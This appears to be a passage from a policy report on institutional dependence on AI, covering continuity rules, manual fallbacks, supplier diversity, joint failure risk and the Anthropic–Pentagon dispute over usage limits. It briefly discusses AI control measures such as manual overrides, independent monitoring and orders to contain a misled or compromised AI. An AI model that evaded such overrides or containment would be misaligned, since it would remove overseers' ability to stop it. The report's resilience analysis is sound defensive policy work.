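| Standard | What it requires | How dependence on AI can remain |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule, US hospitals | Procedures that keep electronic patient data secure in an emergency | Staff may be unable to triage patients without AI |
| CIP-008 and CIP-009, US power | Plans to respond to cyber incidents and recover computer systems | The plan may consist of restoring the AI |
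| EOP-008, US power | Backup control-centre functions that don't depend on the main centre | Both centres may use the same AI service |
| FFIEC continuity handbook, US banks | Plans to resume critical operations within a target time | The bank may have no manual method to use until then |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act, EU banks | Plans for leaving a technology supplier that supports an important function | The next supplier may provide AI too |

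General continuity rules cover AI indirectly. FEMA expects agencies to resume essential functions within 12 hours whatever caused the disruption, and an agency that can't work without AI may miss that deadline. But it could formally meet the requirement by naming a second model as its backup.

### A legal duty to keep a minimum service

Perez would make hospitals, banks and utilities legally responsible for keeping essential services going when AI fails or someone stops it. They would have to provide a minimum level of service set by their sector's rules, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies, but would not have to restore normal service.

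Regulators would have a similar plan of their own, so that they could act without the systems they might order a company to stop. This would help when government lawyers rely on the model they are trying to suspend. Perez also wants institutions to keep offline copies of essential records that no AI agent can reach, and to test that they can restore the records. Any physical equipment that an agent controls would need a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password or technical knowledge.

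The proposal leaves each sector to set the difficult numbers. A useful standard for a hospital might require it to triage 60% of its usual arrivals within 15 minutes, for 30 days, without missing more than an agreed share of life-threatening cases. Without a limit on errors, a hospital could comply by triaging patients quickly but inaccurately. Perez does not estimate the duty's cost or say who would pay. The duty would also not cover some government crisis teams, such as those that brief ministers, because they are neither utilities nor regulators.

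The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before Congress, contains a weaker version. The Homeland Security Secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the technology, and either could itself be AI.

### Acting before reliance becomes hard to reverse

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) are mainly concerned with timing in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. They compare AI with the internet, noting that American utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They expect the same pattern with AI, but with higher stakes, because AI will gradually replace the people who could step in or reverse course.

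The agenda takes established methods for managing the risks of new digital technology and applies them to AI in power, transport and communications. Pendleton and colleagues want federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies to adopt its remedies now, while companies are still building and investment is plentiful, because later changes could be prohibitively expensive. They also point out that AI helps to manage the power grid and AI data centres need power from that grid, so a failure in one could spread to the other.

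Their argument about timing is convincing for skills. If each experienced operator can train two recruits a year, and those recruits can then train others, an office with three experienced operators could have nine within a year. An office with only one would need two years, and an office with none would have to find teachers elsewhere. Waiting makes more sense for safeguards designed around a particular model, because the safeguards could be obsolete before an agency finishes installing them.

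In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. If they are right, agencies may have longer to prepare than the Carnegie paper suggests. But organisations that change slowly are also slow to build a fallback, and some offices have come to depend on AI without their organisation ever deciding that they should. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Much crisis work is open-ended, which is a reason to keep people who can do it.

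### Four positions

Some people would exclude AI from a short list of functions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would exclude it from nuclear targeting. Security Buzz's *AI Is Moving Into Operational Technology* describes guidance that operators of the computers controlling industrial processes should consider whether a process needs AI at all. The best argument for exclusion is its simplicity. A function that never uses AI carries on when AI fails, and its staff practise working without AI every day. Industrial control systems also depend on predictable, repeatable behaviour, which trained models don't reliably provide.

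Others rely on human approval. Few people argue openly that it is enough, but OMB's rules come close, since they require human oversight and make the fail-safe only conditional. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection has also defended keeping a human in the loop. Requiring approval takes few resources and gives a named person the power to refuse. Trained people also catch some errors. The West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. But HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* argues that operators need manual overrides, independent monitoring and clear fallback procedures as well as a person "in the loop."

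A third group wants agencies to use several AI suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders defence and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced models from several companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wants the same. Outages and withdrawals are the AI failures that agencies have most clearly experienced. A second supplier can help with both without slowing staff down. The memorandum has no provision for working without AI. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, proposes protecting the whole supply by treating AI infrastructure as critical infrastructure, because existing rules do not adequately manage risks across the sector.

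The fourth position is that governments have to rely deeply on AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to redesign their work as if current AI had existed from the start. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture reached a similar position because of staff cuts. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report that draws on roundtables with nearly 70 participants, gives another reason, warning that attackers using AI are moving faster than traditional defences. It recommends both AI defences and the ability to keep operating through an attack.

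Officials can combine these positions. Hegseth's memo also requires systems built from replaceable parts, which would make it easier to change suppliers. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how often systems fail together, how well people work without AI, how much harm delay causes and who should control the technology.

### How likely is a shared failure?

People who prefer a second AI supplier to staff who work without AI assume that the two suppliers will rarely fail together. That may be reasonable for outages and withdrawals. For example, other models stayed online when the American government suspended Fable 5. The assumption is much less safe for wrong answers, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

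Supporters of AI-free capacity are also guessing how often every major AI service would fail during a national emergency, since there seems to be no recorded case. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI can handle uncertainty that resembles its training data but struggles with cascading failures that go beyond what its designers assumed, which is a reason to expect AI failures to coincide with crises. They match four modes of human oversight to the complexity of the task, the level of risk and the severity of the consequences.

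Agencies could replace some of the guesswork by running two models on records from past emergencies and counting how often both fail. They would need many records, because even if the models never failed together in 100 independent tests, the true rate of joint failure could still be as high as about 3%. The tests would also be weak evidence of how the models would perform in an emergency unlike any in the records, or during an attack on both.

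### Does refusing AI cost lives?

A parallel team is worth paying for only if it can do the work. The evidence on this comes mostly from pilots and doctors, and it is mixed. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an online essay, argues that hospitals and plants should deliberately test people's manual skills, because a loss of skill will slow them down when delay does the most harm. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which crisis teams handled the same emergency with and without AI, so confidence in either people or AI is still partly guesswork.

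Supporters of AI can reply that refusing it also leads to deaths. They have good evidence for some tasks, including the Swedish trial in which AI helped doctors find more breast cancers. If an emergency service rejected a similarly useful tool to prepare for a failure that might never happen, people could die as a result.

This is a strong objection to excluding AI, but a much weaker one to keeping a fallback, because staff with a fallback still use AI every day. Suppose AI saves five lives a year at a city's emergency call centre but fails badly once every 20 years, and that 40 people die in each failure if the centre has no fallback, or 10 if it has one.

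| Choice | Lives AI saves per year | Average lives lost to AI failure per year | Net lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI with no fallback | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Use AI and keep a fallback | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Exclude AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these invented numbers, excluding AI is the worst choice. AI would save 100 lives in the 20 years between failures, so excluding it would be better than keeping a fallback only if each failure killed more than 100 people despite the fallback. A mistaken nuclear launch could kill many times that number, but a badly sorted queue of emergency calls probably would not kill that many.

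A fallback also costs money. On the earlier illustrative figures, the part-time reserve and AI-free shifts for a national briefing team would cost about $450,000 a year. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, they would justify that cost by preventing one death about every 29 years. That is a modest requirement, but a health service might save more lives with the same money.

There is little reason to think that excluding AI from functions such as comparing authentication codes would cause any deaths. This is less clear for orders to contain an AI, because people working without AI might take longer to find the right data centre, and others could die in the meantime. Excluding AI from those orders, as this report recommends, is a bet that a misled or compromised AI would do more harm than the delay.

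American agencies could set out this reasoning in the impact assessments that OMB requires for high-impact AI. These assessments must already cover the possible effects of "using or not using AI", and an agency could add what would happen if it used the AI and then lost it.

### What does delay cost?

Hegseth's memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI does what its developers and users intend. The memo gives no estimate of either risk. It describes military AI as a race and calls for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release.

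Slow decisions are easy to confuse with slow adoption of new AI models. A slow decision can lead to deaths within minutes, as when a missile is approaching a ship. OMB accepts that some automatic safety systems have to act before anyone can approve what they do. Slow adoption leaves the armed forces with an older model for weeks or months. The resulting harm depends on how much better the new model is and whether an enemy can exploit the difference, which are both hard to measure and may be secret.

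Keeping a fallback need not slow decisions or adoption, since the AI can run at full speed while another group practises without it. Testing does slow adoption. If a new model arrives every month, an agency that takes two weeks to test each one will spend nearly half the year using a model that is no longer the newest. That delay may be acceptable for a briefing tool but not for a defence against an attack that the old model can't detect.

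The memo could also discourage drills without AI. Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a funding review, so a commander who tested whether staff could plan without it might put the exercise's budget at risk. Running the same exercise twice, once with AI and once without, would arguably satisfy the rule and produce better evidence.

Deep reliance on AI can also be a military weakness. If an enemy knows that a headquarters can't plan without AI, it has more reason to attack the data centres, networks or models that the headquarters uses. Neither Hegseth's memo nor the White House memorandum weighs this danger against the advantage of speed, though the White House does order agencies to secure their AI and its supply chain.

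### Who should control the tool?

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who could set limits on Claude, so better evidence about failures would not have settled their dispute. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could give the government vast new surveillance powers and that the law had not caught up, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he wrote that autonomous weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He had offered to help make such weapons more reliable, but the department had not accepted. As far as he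 knew, the two limits had not held back military use of Claude.

The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that its own policies restricted autonomous weapons, so the contract didn't need to mention either. A senior official told CBS News that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" and put troops at risk. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, adds that the department could not accept private companies dictating how it used a tool from mission to mission. Michael offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing, but Anthropic thought the accompanying legal language would let the military disregard the limits.

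Both sides had a reasonable point. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company, and a commander needs to know before a mission whether a tool will work. But Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military, and said its limits covered broad areas of use. A promise of "all lawful purposes" also doesn't protect anyone from a use that the law doesn't address. The restrictions on autonomous weapons were especially easy to change because they were the department's own policy. In June 2026 the White House ordered the department to update that policy within 90 days and review it every year.

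The courts have considered whether the government could lawfully blacklist Anthropic, which is a narrower question than who should set the limits. A California judge struck down one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court in Washington upheld the other because the majority found that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see a national security risk in keeping Claude in its systems (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

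In June, before either ruling, the White House memorandum extended the Pentagon's position to other national security agencies. As far as the law allows, these agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including the rule that no company may disable military AI without the government's approval. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The requirement protects users from a supplier that withdraws its model, but makes it more likely that the government will withdraw the model itself, which would also take it away from staff who depend on it.

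Reliance also weakens an agency's position in negotiations. The Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude, and a supplier that is hard to replace can demand more. An agency with a working fallback could reject a supplier's terms without stopping its work. It could also more easily accept limits like Anthropic's, because staff could keep working if the model refused a request.

Congress could write the limits into law, and they would then bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. The Senate committee's draft defence act would set some of these limits for autonomous weapons.
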